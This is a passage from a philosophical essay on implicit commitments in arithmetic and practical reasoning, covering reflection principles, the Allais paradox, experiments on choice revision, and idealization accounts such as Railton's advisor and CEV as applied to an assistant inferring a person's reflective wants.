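Horsten argues that Nora can come to know that PA is consistent in this way without having justified it. She is *entitled* to the belief because her project depends on it, she has no reason to doubt it, and any attempt to justify it would rest on assumptions that are no more secure. She must also be justified in believing the axioms. A follower who trusts a guru merely because he seems holy can go through similar reflections, but isn't entitled to conclude that the guru is reliable.

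Horsten denies that Nora's new belief, that PA is consistent, was in her mind beforehand, even unconsciously. So she had relied on PA's consistency without tacitly believing in it.

He also rejects Feferman's "ought". Nora may retreat to a more cautious acceptance at stage 2, and Horsten knows mathematicians who accept set theory in this cautious way. A finitist may stop at stage 1, because that stage requires an inductive argument that finitism doesn't allow. Horsten thinks it would be irrational to reach stage 2, treat an inconsistency as a real possibility and still fully believe every axiom. This requirement resembles a wide-scope one, since Nora can satisfy it by changing either attitude. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) cites Horsten for the claim that accepting PA rationally commits a person to accepting $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$, which is a stronger claim than he defends.

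Cezary Cieśliński's account, which Horsten compares with his own, relies on the idea of *believability*. A person who reflects on a theory $K$ comes to accept that whatever $K$ proves is believable. This and some further principles let them show that a reflection principle for $K$ is also believable. They may then accept the reflection principle itself, unless they have an overriding reason not to. This exception lets them stop when reflection leads to an absurd conclusion.

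### The argument from certainty

Brauer offers a more direct argument. A claim is *mathematically certain* for someone who has no mathematical grounds for doubting it, whatever philosophical doubts they may have about numbers. His example is Robinson arithmetic ($Q$), which has only a few simple axioms and no induction, but is still strong enough for Gödel's theorem to apply. Write $\Box\psi$ for "$\psi$ is mathematically certain" and $\alpha$ for the conjunction of $Q$'s axioms. Brauer's premises are

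$$\Box\big(\alpha \rightarrow (\mathrm{Prov}_Q(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) \rightarrow \varphi)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \Box(\psi \rightarrow \theta) \rightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\theta).$$

The first means it is certain that if the axioms hold, so does anything provable from them. The second means that certainty carries over from premises to conclusion. So if $\alpha$ is certain, local reflection for $Q$ is certain too. Anyone who doubted it would have to imagine $Q$ proving something false, which could happen only if one of the axioms were false.

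Brauer requires that the person grasp the theory under a description they can recognize as listing what they accept. This excludes Tait's finitist, who accepts each axiom of PRA but can't survey them all, because that requires a general concept of a function. Brauer concedes to Isaacson that a creature could understand the numbers well enough to accept PA and yet lack the concept of a proof, so he limits the thesis to creatures that have this concept, as humans can.

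The argument doesn't extend easily to theories that people believe with less than certainty. A similar argument about justified belief would imply that nobody could justifiably believe an inconsistent theory, but Frege seems to have justifiably believed one until he received Russell's letter.

Even for $Q$, the argument depends heavily on its first premise. This premise is hard to deny, but $Q$ can't prove it, since together with the axioms it would imply that $Q$ is consistent. So a person who is certain of the premise already accepts something about proofs in $Q$ that goes beyond $Q$.

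### Reflecting too much

In the lecture slides *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (2026), Volker Halbach suggests that implicit commitment is "a delusion". He suspects that we always quickly add a theory of truth for the system we accept, informally prove that its theorems are true, and then forget what we added. He also objects to Horsten's shortcut, because such proofs are not trivial and logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating rules of proof.

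He adds what he calls the *overthinking objection*, that the thesis might commit people who accept a reasonable system to accepting every sentence. It is easy to find an unreasonable system with this problem, such as PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's theorem this system is consistent if PA is, but anyone who accepts it and then accepts its consistency contradicts the new axiom. Few people would mind if the thesis ruled that system out.

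Halbach's better example adds to PA a predicate "true" that also applies to sentences containing the word "true". Its axioms are natural; for instance, a negation is true exactly when the sentence it negates isn't. The system proves nothing new about numbers, and he finds it reasonable. We can then add the claim that everything the system proves is true, and repeat this for each new system. After any finite number of steps, the arithmetical theorems are all still true. But if we combine all the finite steps and add the claim once more for the combined system, we get a contradiction.

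A defender of the thesis could say that the starting system was unreasonable, but would need to explain what was wrong with it apart from the fact that reflection led to a contradiction. Halbach leaves the objection open until there are more examples and a sharper version of the thesis. His example at least counts against assuming that a person who is permitted to reflect once is permitted to go on reflecting forever. Cieśliński's exception for overriding reasons would let that person stop before reaching the contradiction, but they couldn't use it to work out in advance where to stop.

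### Accepting a theory as a tool

If Nora takes the cautious option at stage 2, she will use PA as if it were true unless she finds a contradiction. Her published work may look the same, but she no longer fully believes the axioms, so she can rationally remain agnostic about their consistency.

William Reinhardt treated a formal theory of truth, which Feferman had based on Saul Kripke's ideas, as an instrument for finding out which sentences are true, without accepting everything it proves. In *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, Castaldo and Głowacki (2024) argue that, under reasonable assumptions, this instrumental acceptance still brings commitments beyond the theory, but weaker ones than foundational acceptance, which means accepting the theory itself as true.

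A case that Brauer takes from Parikh's early work shows why the commitments might be weaker. Some theories are inconsistent, but every proof of a contradiction in them is too long for anyone to carry out. A person who used such a theory only for calculation might never go wrong, because they need only the proofs they will actually use to be safe. But someone who believes the axioms has a false belief even if nobody ever finds the contradiction.

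Two people can therefore accept the same axioms, with the same logical consequences, and still have different commitments. This can also happen outside mathematics. Suppose Ana buys fish according to a guide that rates farms by how they treat their animals. If she fully believes every rating, she can't also think that some may well be wrong. But if she accepts the same ratings only because the guide is the best she has, she can expect a few mistakes and keep using it.

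## What wanting one thing commits a person to wanting

An assistant that knew all of Ana's beliefs, and everything they entail, would still need to know what she wants before it could shop for her. Wants, plans and values also create commitments. A *practical commitment* is something a person is rationally bound to intend, prefer or value, given what they already intend, prefer or value.

### Plans, preferences and principles

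Suppose Ana intends to catch the seven o'clock train to Porto, and knows that she will miss it unless she gets up at six. She is committed to getting up at six, even if she hasn't thought about it and has set her alarm for half past six. The commitment comes from her intention, so someone who would merely like to see Porto one day can stay in bed without being irrational. Ana is also committed only to *necessary* means. If she intends to be in Porto by noon, and could drive or take a later train, she has to choose some way of getting there, but no particular one. The requirement has wide scope, so she can also meet it by calling off the trip.

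If Ana prefers sardines to hake and hake to prawns, most decision theorists hold that she is committed to preferring sardines to prawns, a requirement they call *transitivity*. A popular argument for it is that someone whose preferences ran in a circle would pay a little for each swap, and could end up with the fish they started with and less money. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, point out that such arguments are not valid in general. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms became the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, relied on introspection instead. When he noticed that his preferences ran in a circle, he felt uncomfortable "in much the same way" as when someone showed him a contradiction in his beliefs, and he found it easy to reverse one of the preferences. Transitivity doesn't determine which one to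 reverse, just as a contradiction doesn't determine which belief to give up.

A general principle commits a person to following it in each case it covers. If Ana resolves to buy nothing that funds animal suffering, and believes that buying a certain product would fund it, she is committed to not buying that product. Many wants sound like principles but commit people to less. Someone who wants to eat more fish isn't committed to eating any particular fish, or to eating fish on any particular day.

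### Wanting a tooth filled

Ana has a decayed tooth and wants her dentist to fill it. That the dentist fills her decayed tooth entails that she has a decayed tooth. If wanting worked like believing, she would be committed to wanting tooth decay, and she obviously isn't. Writing $W\varphi$ for "Ana wants it to be the case that $\varphi$", the following rule fails:

$$\text{If } \varphi \vdash \psi \text{ and } W\varphi, \text{ then Ana is committed to } W\psi.$$

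The matching rule for belief is plausible because truth carries over from $\varphi$ to $\psi$. Ana can't be right that the dentist is filling her decayed tooth and wrong that she has one. Desirability doesn't carry over in this way. She would rank three situations as follows, with the best first:

1. Her tooth is healthy.
2. Her tooth is decayed and the dentist fills it.
3. Her tooth is decayed and nobody fills it.

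When someone says that she wants a filling, she takes the decay as given and compares having the tooth filled with leaving it unfilled. If we ask whether she wants the decay, she compares a healthy tooth with a decayed one, and she prefers the healthy one.

Weaker consequences also cause trouble. In 1941 the Danish philosopher Alf Ross raised the puzzle that the command "post the letter" seems to imply "post the letter or burn it". If Ana believes that Marco posted her letter, also believing that he posted it or burned it is pointless but harmless. But if she wanted him to post it or burn it, he could satisfy that desire by burning it.

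People can also want incompatible things without making a mistake. Ana may want to spend all of August in Porto and also want to spend all of it in Lisbon. If she believed she would do both, at least one of her beliefs would be false, and in classical logic she would be committed to every claim. Her two wants don't commit her to anything absurd, though she can't satisfy both. Intentions are more like beliefs in this respect, because she can't sensibly plan to do both.

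However, people don't intend everything they expect to result from their intentions. Ana expects the dentist's injection to numb her lip, but she doesn't intend that, and her plan hasn't failed if her lip doesn't go numb. She still has to plan around the numbness, so she shouldn't also intend to give a speech half an hour later. If she learned that the filling would cost a month's wages, she would have a reason to reconsider it. So the consequences of what she wants affect what she should do, even when she isn't committed to wanting them. An assistant that treated them all as things she wants would seriously misunderstand her.

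### Levi's value commitments

Levi extended his account of commitment to values in *Hard Choices* (1986). He treats a value commitment as a constraint on how a person may evaluate their options, rather than as a list of wants together with everything those wants entail. Moral principles can impose such constraints, but so can professional duties, economic interests, political loyalties, personal projects and aesthetic values.

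In his example, Jones has borrowed money from Smith and can repay her in cash, repay her by check or not repay her at all. Jones endorses the obligation to repay his debts. This requires him to rank cash above not repaying, and a check above not repaying, but it doesn't say how cash and a check compare. Leaving ties aside, two rankings are permissible:

$$\text{cash} \succ \text{check} \succ \text{not repaying} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{check} \succ \text{cash} \succ \text{not repaying}.$$

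Levi stresses that Jones's commitment does not make cash and a check equally good. If Jones ranked them equal, any small advantage, such as saving the price of a stamp, would decide his choice. That saving may not be enough if he has left their ranking open.

In the chapter *Choice and Foreknowledge*, Levi calls the set of permissible rankings a *value structure*, and calls an option *V-admissible* if it is best on at least one of them. Repaying in cash and repaying by check are both V-admissible, but failing to repay is not. Levi holds that people often have to choose before they have worked out how to balance their values, and that a rational act only has to be V-admissible. He rejects the assumption, made by most theories of rational choice, that a person has a single ranking and should pick the top option.

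Suppose Ana has promised her sister that she will bring prawns to a family lunch, and the only prawns on sale are farmed. She also refuses to pay for suffering, which had never before conflicted with keeping a promise. In *Conflict and Inquiry*, the last chapter of his book, Levi follows the American philosopher John Dewey in holding that such conflicts start people inquiring into their values. Until Ana resolves hers, she can treat both a ranking that favours the promise and one that favours the prawns' welfare as permissible, and either choice is then admissible. If she buys the prawns, we can't conclude that she thinks promises matter more than suffering, because she may have had to choose before resolving the conflict.

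The contrast between therapy and inquiry also applies here. Levi thinks our knowledge of good and evil is as incomplete as our knowledge of nature. In *Moral Struggle*, he describes a different view, on which Adam, after eating the forbidden fruit, knew exactly what was good and lacked only the will to do it. If we were like Adam, we would need moral training but not moral inquiry. If Ana keeps buying prawns out of habit after deciding not to, therapy may help. But it can't settle what she should do about the lunch, because her values don't yet determine the answer.

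### Allais's gambles

The most famous case of someone finding a conflict in his own preferences is Savage's. In May 1952, he presented the axioms he was developing for rational choice at a conference in Paris. Over lunch, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices. The amounts below are the ones Savage later used in his book, and are equivalent to about ten times as much in 2020 money.

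| | Gamble | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | Gamble 1 | \$500,000 for certain |
| | Gamble 2 | 10% chance of \$2,500,000, 89% chance of \$500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Situation 2 | Gamble 3 | 11% chance of \$500,000, 89% chance of nothing |
| | Gamble 4 | 10% chance of \$2,500,000, 90% chance of nothing |

Savage chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as many people do. In the first situation, the chance of a much larger fortune doesn't seem worth even a small risk of leaving with nothing. In the second, the chances of winning are almost equal, so the larger prize looks better.

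These choices conflict with Savage's theory, which requires a person to choose as if maximizing *expected utility*. We assign each prize a number for how much the person values it, multiply each number by the probability of the prize, and add up the results. Let $u(x)$ be the value to Savage of $x$ million dollars. His preference for Gamble 1 means that

$$u(0.5) > 0.10\,u(2.5) + 0.89\,u(0.5) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

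and if we subtract $0.89\,u(0.5)$ from both sides, we get

$$0.11\,u(0.5) > 0.10\,u(2.5) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

His preference for Gamble 4 means that

$$0.10\,u(2.5) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(0.5) + 0.89\,u(0),$$

and if we subtract $0.89\,u(0)$ from both sides, we get

$$0.10\,u(2.5) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(0.5).$$

The two results contradict each other, so no values for the three prizes can make sense of both choices.

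To find out where he had gone wrong, Savage imagined a lottery with one hundred tickets that would produce the same four gambles:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | \$500,000 | \$500,000 | \$500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | \$0 | \$2,500,000 | \$500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | \$500,000 | \$500,000 | \$0 |
| Gamble 4 | \$0 | \$2,500,000 | \$0 |

In each situation, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage picks. One of his axioms says that a preference between two options should not depend on cases where they have the same outcome. He justified this axiom with what he called the *sure-thing principle*. His example is a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. If the businessman would buy it knowing the Republican would win, and would also buy it knowing the Democrat would win, he should buy it without knowing who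 will win.

So Savage ignored tickets 12 to 100. On tickets 1 to 11 the two situations are identical, and in both he had to decide whether to give up an outright gift of \$500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning \$2,500,000. He preferred the gift, so he still preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but now also preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. He wrote that in reversing his original choice of Gamble 4 "I have corrected an error," though he still felt some attraction to that choice.

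### Which choice was the mistake?

Savage could resolve the conflict by switching to Gamble 3, as he did, by switching to Gamble 2, or by giving up the axiom. Before he thought about the tickets, his preference for Gamble 1 committed him, given the axiom, to preferring Gamble 3, but his preference for Gamble 4 equally committed him to preferring Gamble 2.

Savage's preference for the gift over the 10-to-1 chance decided the matter. In Dietrich and colleagues' reconstruction, this preference came to him when he looked at the gambles in terms of tickets, not through reasoning. He then used the sure-thing principle to infer that Gamble 3 was better than Gamble 4. They follow John Broome's view that reasoning can give a person a new attitude but can't remove an old one. So for a moment Savage would have preferred each of the two gambles to the other. His old preference then faded, or he stopped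 regarding it as a real preference.

The old preference won't necessarily be the one that fades. Allais had stated every prize and probability clearly, and Savage hadn't misread any of them, made a reasoning error or given in to temptation. A theory that defines people's good as what they would want with full information wouldn't settle his case, because he had the information from the start. Dietrich and colleagues think he trusted the preference he formed with the tickets in mind because he approved of that way of looking at the problem. That approval is natural for someone whose theory describes choices by such tables. Another person might follow every step, notice the conflict and keep Gamble 4, or switch to Gamble 3 and then switch back when looking at percentages again.

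Savage tries to explain how a preference can be an error, using the example of a man buying a car for \$2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to \$2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend \$93.85 on a radio for it. Savage concludes that the man's first inclination was a mistake. But Savage doesn't say why the man should trust his feeling about \$93.85 on its own more than his feeling about the total, when he might be too careful with small sums rather than careless with large ones.

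The case is good evidence that Savage was committed to his axiom before the lunch, since he had been defending it at the same conference. It is much weaker evidence that he was already committed to preferring Gamble 3, because the preference that settled the question may not have existed until he imagined the tickets.

### Showing other people the conflict

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would react as Savage did. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices, and 59% chose as Savage had at lunch. The rest chose the less risky gamble both times, which fits the axiom. Those who had broken the axiom then read an argument for it by a fictional Dr. S, and the others read an argument for Allais's choices by a fictional Dr. A. Everyone could then choose again. Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr. A was slightly more persuasive than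 Dr. S. The sample was small, and no money was at stake.

Experimenters in Osnabrück later repeated the study online with 147 people, who stood to receive the outcome of one of their choices. The results were as follows:

| First choices | Argument they read | Fitted the axiom afterwards | Broke the axiom afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people broke the axiom | Savage's | 32 (53%) | 28 (47%) |
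| 87 people fitted the axiom | Allais's | 54 (62%) | 33 (38%) |

Savage's argument persuaded about half of the people who read it, but Allais's persuaded enough others that the overall share who broke the axiom stayed at 41%. These participants had seen the gambles set out by ticket number from the start, much as in Savage's table, so seeing them that way was not enough to make everyone choose as Savage did.

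The arguments may have affected the two ways of breaking the axiom differently. Before reading them, people were about as likely to choose the counterparts of Gambles 2 and 3 as those of Gambles 1 and 4. Afterwards, 50 people made Allais's choices and only 11 made the reverse ones. Nobody had offered a reason for the reverse pattern, and many of those who had shown it seem to have accepted that it was a slip.

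The design can't show whether the 32 people who moved towards the axiom were already committed to it, because nobody asked participants what they thought of the axiom before showing them the conflict. Some may have had settled views that the argument brought out, while others may have found the argument convincing. If we treat a move towards the axiom as evidence of an earlier commitment to it, we should also treat the moves of the 33 people who went the other way as evidence that they had no such commitment.

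Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did ask first. Their laboratory experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, and three stages:

1. Participants saw general rules of choice, with coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether they would rather let it make a choice for them or make that choice themselves. One of these decisions could determine their pay.
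2. They made 33 choices among lotteries, which the experimenters had designed to tempt people into breaking the rules.
3. Whenever a participant had broken a rule they had selected, they saw the rule and their choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

The rules included six standard axioms, among them transitivity, and six opposites that the experimenters had deliberately made unattractive, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". On average, about 85% of participants selected each axiom and about 10% selected each opposite. Yet people who selected an axiom were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't selected it, a difference that could easily be chance.

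Two of the axioms are especially relevant to Savage's case. According to *Independence*, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after we mix each in the same proportion with a third lottery. According to *Branch independence*, if two mixtures share a component, replacing it with a different shared component should not change your preference. Allais's gambles test branch independence, because Gambles 1 and 2 share an 89% chance of \$500,000, and replacing that with an 89% chance of nothing gives Gambles 3 and 4.

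The next table shows how participants dealt with having violated rules they had selected. The percentages are shares of violations, and one person could have several.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule and kept the choices | Left both as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
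| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| The six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

When people resolved a conflict by either dropping the axiom or changing their choices, but not both, they usually changed their choices, as Savage did. When the conflict was with one of the axioms' unattractive opposites, they more often dropped the rule. This is better evidence of prior commitment than the earlier studies provide, because participants had accepted the axioms before they saw any conflict. The experimenters had also told them not to select a rule if they thought it would sometimes fail to give them their favourite option. For branch independence, nobody dropped the axiom while keeping their choices, though 22 violations are too few to support a strong conclusion.

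The third of violations that people left alone are harder to interpret. People may have endorsed a principle in general while making an exception, or they may have been tired. In one version of the experiment, turning down a rule cost \$1, so people selected more rules and had more conflicts to resolve. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first chance to resolve one for a given axiom and 65% at their last, which suggests that tiredness played a part.

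Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online version with 500 people, which tested independence and its opposite. Three quarters selected independence and one quarter selected the opposite. But once people had selected a rule, they treated the two almost identically:

| Rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule and kept the choices | Left both as they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 31% | 24% | 40% |
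| Its opposite | 31% | 22% | 41% |

If the 31% who changed their choices to fit independence had recognized a principle they really held, we would expect fewer people to change their choices to fit a rule that hardly anyone would defend. Online participants may have been less attentive, and Nielsen and Rehbeck found that those who understood the instructions poorly were more likely to select the opposite rule. Still, some people seem to have changed their choices simply to follow a rule they saw on the screen.

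Scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers such as the bat-and-ball problem, support the same conclusion. When their choices conflicted with the independence axiom, people with below-average scores changed their choices more often than they dropped the axiom (36% to 17%). People with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% to 30%). So the people who seemed best at checking their first thoughts were not the most inclined to side with the axiom. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had changed them all to follow it. That person may have had no settled preference and used the rule to form one.

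### Defending answers they never gave

All these experiments depend on people's reports about what they accept. The Swedish psychologists Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues have shown how unreliable such reports can be. In a 2012 study, they asked 160 people to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a paper form. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be free to monitor email to fight crime. The form was rigged so that when participants turned the page, a strip bearing two of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should.

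The experimenters then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many gave clear arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

The same group used a similar trick during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. They asked voters about issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, and secretly altered enough answers to move each person into the other camp. Participants noticed at most 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of participants accepted the overall score based on them. When asked again how they meant to vote, up to 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions, whereas ordinary polls had found at most 10% of voters open to this.

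These results show that a person can sincerely endorse a view, and argue for it well, without having held it before the conversation, but not that people have no settled moral or political commitments. Some participants noticed the changes, and those who didn't may have misremembered their answers or had only a weak opinion on those issues. A person can also have a commitment and fail to recognize a statement that conflicts with it, as Jones can fail to connect two facts about a family. We would learn more by checking whether the same people had acted on their original answer for years, or whether they noticed when a reversed statement conflicted with something else they cared about.

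The comparison does weaken the evidence from experiments on axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people a rule and truthfully told them they had selected it. Hall and Johansson's participants accepted statements falsely presented as their own. A useful follow-up would tell some people they had selected an axiom they had turned down. If they changed their choices to fit it as often as people who had selected it, we couldn't treat the change as a sign of prior commitment.

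Asking for reasons can make the problem worse. In a later experiment by the same research group, led by Thomas Strandberg and published in 2018, people again saw altered versions of their political answers. Some only had to confirm the answers, while others also had to argue for them. Both groups' opinions moved towards the altered answers and were still different a week later, but the shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. So if an assistant attributed the wrong view of prawns to Ana and asked her to explain it, she could end up adopting that view.

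## Which commitments an idealization procedure should start from

An assistant that doesn't want to talk Ana into anything could use an idealization procedure to predict what she would want on reflection. But the assistant has to start from a description of Ana as she is now, and the prediction may depend on which of her commitments that description includes.

### Three improved versions of a person

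Philosophers have explained a person's good in terms of an improved version of that person since at least 1874, when Henry Sidgwick considered the idea. In its simplest form, something is good for Ana if she would want it once she was fully informed. A writer on the forum LessWrong, crazy88, describes a problem with this. If Ana wants to see a film, she has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed Ana would already know and wouldn't want to look it up.

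In 1986 Peter Railton avoided the problem by treating the improved person as an advisor. On his account, Ana's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. The advisor already knows what is in the blue packet of crackers, so she doesn't need to read the label, but she might want the actual Ana to read it.

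On Michael Smith's account of reasons for action, as Baker formulates it in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Ana has most reason to do whatever her omniscient and perfectly rational counterpart would do, or would advise her to do, in her circumstances. The counterpart has to know everything, not just the relevant facts, because we can't say which facts are relevant without already knowing what Ana has reason to do.

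Baker argues that no such counterpart could exist. The counterpart would know from the state of her own brain whether she was going to buy prawns, and once certain, she could not rationally deliberate about it. So we can't perfect every part of good deliberation at once. The argument is a problem for theories that explain all practical reasons through a perfect agent, and Baker leaves open whether it also works against narrower accounts such as Railton's. The argument matters less to an assistant, which needs only a better-informed Ana.

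CEV, the goal that Yudkowsky proposed for a very powerful AI, is based on what people would want if they knew the facts they are missing, such as which box holds Fred's diamond, had more time and ability to think, were "more the people we wished we were", and had developed in one another's company. The AI then acts where these extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people might never agree on the best pizza topping, so it should leave toppings alone. Agreement is not a majority vote, and a strong wish can outweigh a weak one. Arbital suggests that a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals could be decisive, since few other people would gain much from hurting them.

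| | Starts from | Adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railton's advisor | Ana's motives and situation | Full, vivid information and freedom from errors in reasoning | What the advisor would want Ana to want |
| Smith's rational agent | Ana's desires and circumstances | All true beliefs and perfectly working rational capacities | What the agent would do or advise |
| CEV | A model of Ana's mind, perhaps a complete record of her brain | Knowledge, thinking time and ability, the changes she wishes for in herself, and contact with others | What her extrapolated self and other people's agree on |

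These definitions are more specific about what to add than about what to start from. A record of Ana's brain would include her principle about suffering, her liking for prawns and whatever makes her reach for the freezer door, but nothing in it would be labelled as a value. In a comment on crazy88's article, Yudkowsky says that an AI would ideally use such a record to separate what the person ultimately values from what they believe, replace their beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the decision again. If a man is about to drink bleach that he thinks is water, the result is that he wants water. Yudkowsky adds that real human decisions are too messy for one such substitution to be enough.

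### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how reliable an extrapolation is:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. For example, there might be a 30% chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can work out.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. A person is muddled if they wouldn't want a banana when they had one, but would complain if they didn't get one.
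- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree. At a medium distance, they would need a lot of education and argument first, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

The distance is short if Ana would agree that buying farmed prawns is wrong as soon as a friend put her three beliefs together. There is spread if she might equally well narrow her principle instead, depending on which article she read first. There is muddle if she would feel guilty about buying the prawns but also cheated if she didn't buy them.

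Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should rarely extrapolate far from what the friend wants now. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should defer to him, because people are bad at such predictions and too eager to run one another's lives. He allows a powerful AI to extrapolate further, but suggests that it should act more readily on a distant "no" than on a distant "yes". If our far-future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that is a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. If the spread and muddle are too great, the AI should stop rather than guess.

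### Starting from what Ana says

The narrowest starting point includes only what Ana avows. Its great advantage is that she can check the record and correct it if it is wrong. Friends who see the "real Ana" in her principle or in her Friday order may be reading in their own values, and this rule prevents that.

But people never state most of what they care about. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake includes life, health, pleasure, happiness and 25 others, and according to Arbital it is probably still incomplete. Yudkowsky warns that an AI working from ten stated principles would disregard everything they left out. For example, it might protect people from harm by restricting their liberty, because nobody had thought to mention liberty.

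Ana's three beliefs all count against buying prawns. She likes eating them, but she has never announced this as one of her values, so it doesn't appear in the description. An improved Ana who started from her avowals would give up prawns without regret, since the description includes no reason to eat them. The assistant would have produced this result by leaving out her enjoyment of prawns, though it might look like a victory for her principles.

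People can also avow values they don't hold. Railton (1986) remarks in *Moral Realism* that we wouldn't believe someone who claimed to value honesty but never showed the slightest urge to act honestly when it was easy. A rule based only on avowals would still count honesty among that person's values. Ana's orders are weaker evidence against her avowal, because she has never connected her principle with prawns. We would learn more from whether she avoids other products she knows involve suffering.

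### Adding what she has never said

A wider rule also includes tacit and dispositional attitudes. Yudkowsky supports it with a second story about Fred, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, paperclips or the solar system. Fred still has wishes that bear on all three, because he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips. In Ana's case, this rule would include her liking for prawns and her tacit belief that the prawns in Friday's packet were farmed, so it would describe the person who does the shopping much better than the narrower rule does.

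But it also includes attitudes a person rejects. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve must be stopped from hurting people. Fred actually hates Steve, and his stated reason is a rationalization. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If an AI reduced the hatred in its model of Fred, the modelled Fred would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of what Fred wants.

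This gives Fred's wish to be a certain sort of person priority over his desire to kill Steve. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has long leaned towards idealizing accounts of value, asks what justifies that priority, since both are desires of Fred's. The answer seems obvious when the desire is murderous, but not in Ana's case. She might wish that she didn't like prawns, or that she could enjoy dinner without worrying about animals. If the assistant deleted whatever she wished away, the first wish would remove her liking for prawns and the second would weaken her principle. The assistant would do better to keep the attitude in the description and note how she feels about having it, so that the procedure can weigh the two.

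### Asking what she would accept

Yudkowsky writes that there may be light within him that he doesn't realize but "would acknowledge if shown". We could turn this into a rule that the description of Ana includes whatever she would accept on being shown it. The rule handles entailed commitments in an appealing way. If she would accept that buying farmed prawns is wrong, the description includes that claim, and if she would narrow her principle instead, it includes the narrower principle. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues for a related limit on Railton's account. What Ana's advisor could reasonably want her to want depends on what information the advisor could reliably convey to her.

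The experiments on revised choices and altered questionnaires suggest that what people accept depends on how it is presented. Arbital gives the example of a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help is to work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varies wildly with the wording of the explanation, Arbital proposes falling back on simpler help, such as letting them choose their own toppings.

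An article on extrapolated volition at LessWrong distinguishes valid arguments from those that merely change a person's mind. Its extreme example of the second kind is a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the brain. Carlsmith describes a harder case, a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call the novel brainwashing before reading it, but would say afterwards that it had opened their eyes.

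We could make the rule more cautious by counting only what Ana would accept however the case was put to her, as long as it was put fairly. Let $P$ be the set of fair presentations and $A_p$ the set of claims she would accept after presentation $p$. The description would then include only

$$\bigcap_{p \in P} A_p,$$

the claims that belong to every $A_p$. If film from a prawn farm would lead her to keep her principle, and a talk with a fishing family would lead her to narrow it, neither response goes in. This makes the rule more reliable, but someone still has to decide which presentations are fair. The LessWrong article would use the conditions that the person herself would endorse for telling good arguments from tricks. That helps only as far as Ana has a view about them.

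The rule is also an odd starting point. Showing Ana a consequence of her beliefs is already a way of improving her thinking, so the procedure would have begun before its input was complete. The rule is more useful at the end, when the assistant can check whether the actual Ana would recognize a proposed result as hers.

### Adding everything that follows

The widest rule includes everything that follows from what Ana accepts. Its description of her doesn't depend on how quick or alert she is, or on who is talking to her. It also seems harmless, since an improved Ana would find these consequences anyway.

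However, a closed set can't distinguish Ana from her friend Bea, who objects to prawn farms on independent grounds. If Ana learned through the procedure that prawns feel nothing, the assistant might still keep them out of her basket because of a conclusion she no longer had any reason to believe. The rule works even worse for wants, since wanting a tooth filled would commit Ana to wanting tooth decay. A single contradiction among her beliefs would also add every claim to the list.

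We could avoid the first problem by recording which beliefs each consequence rests on. But an assistant that kept that record could work out consequences whenever it needed them, so it would have no reason to add them to the description in advance.

| Starting point | What it includes about prawns | Main risk |
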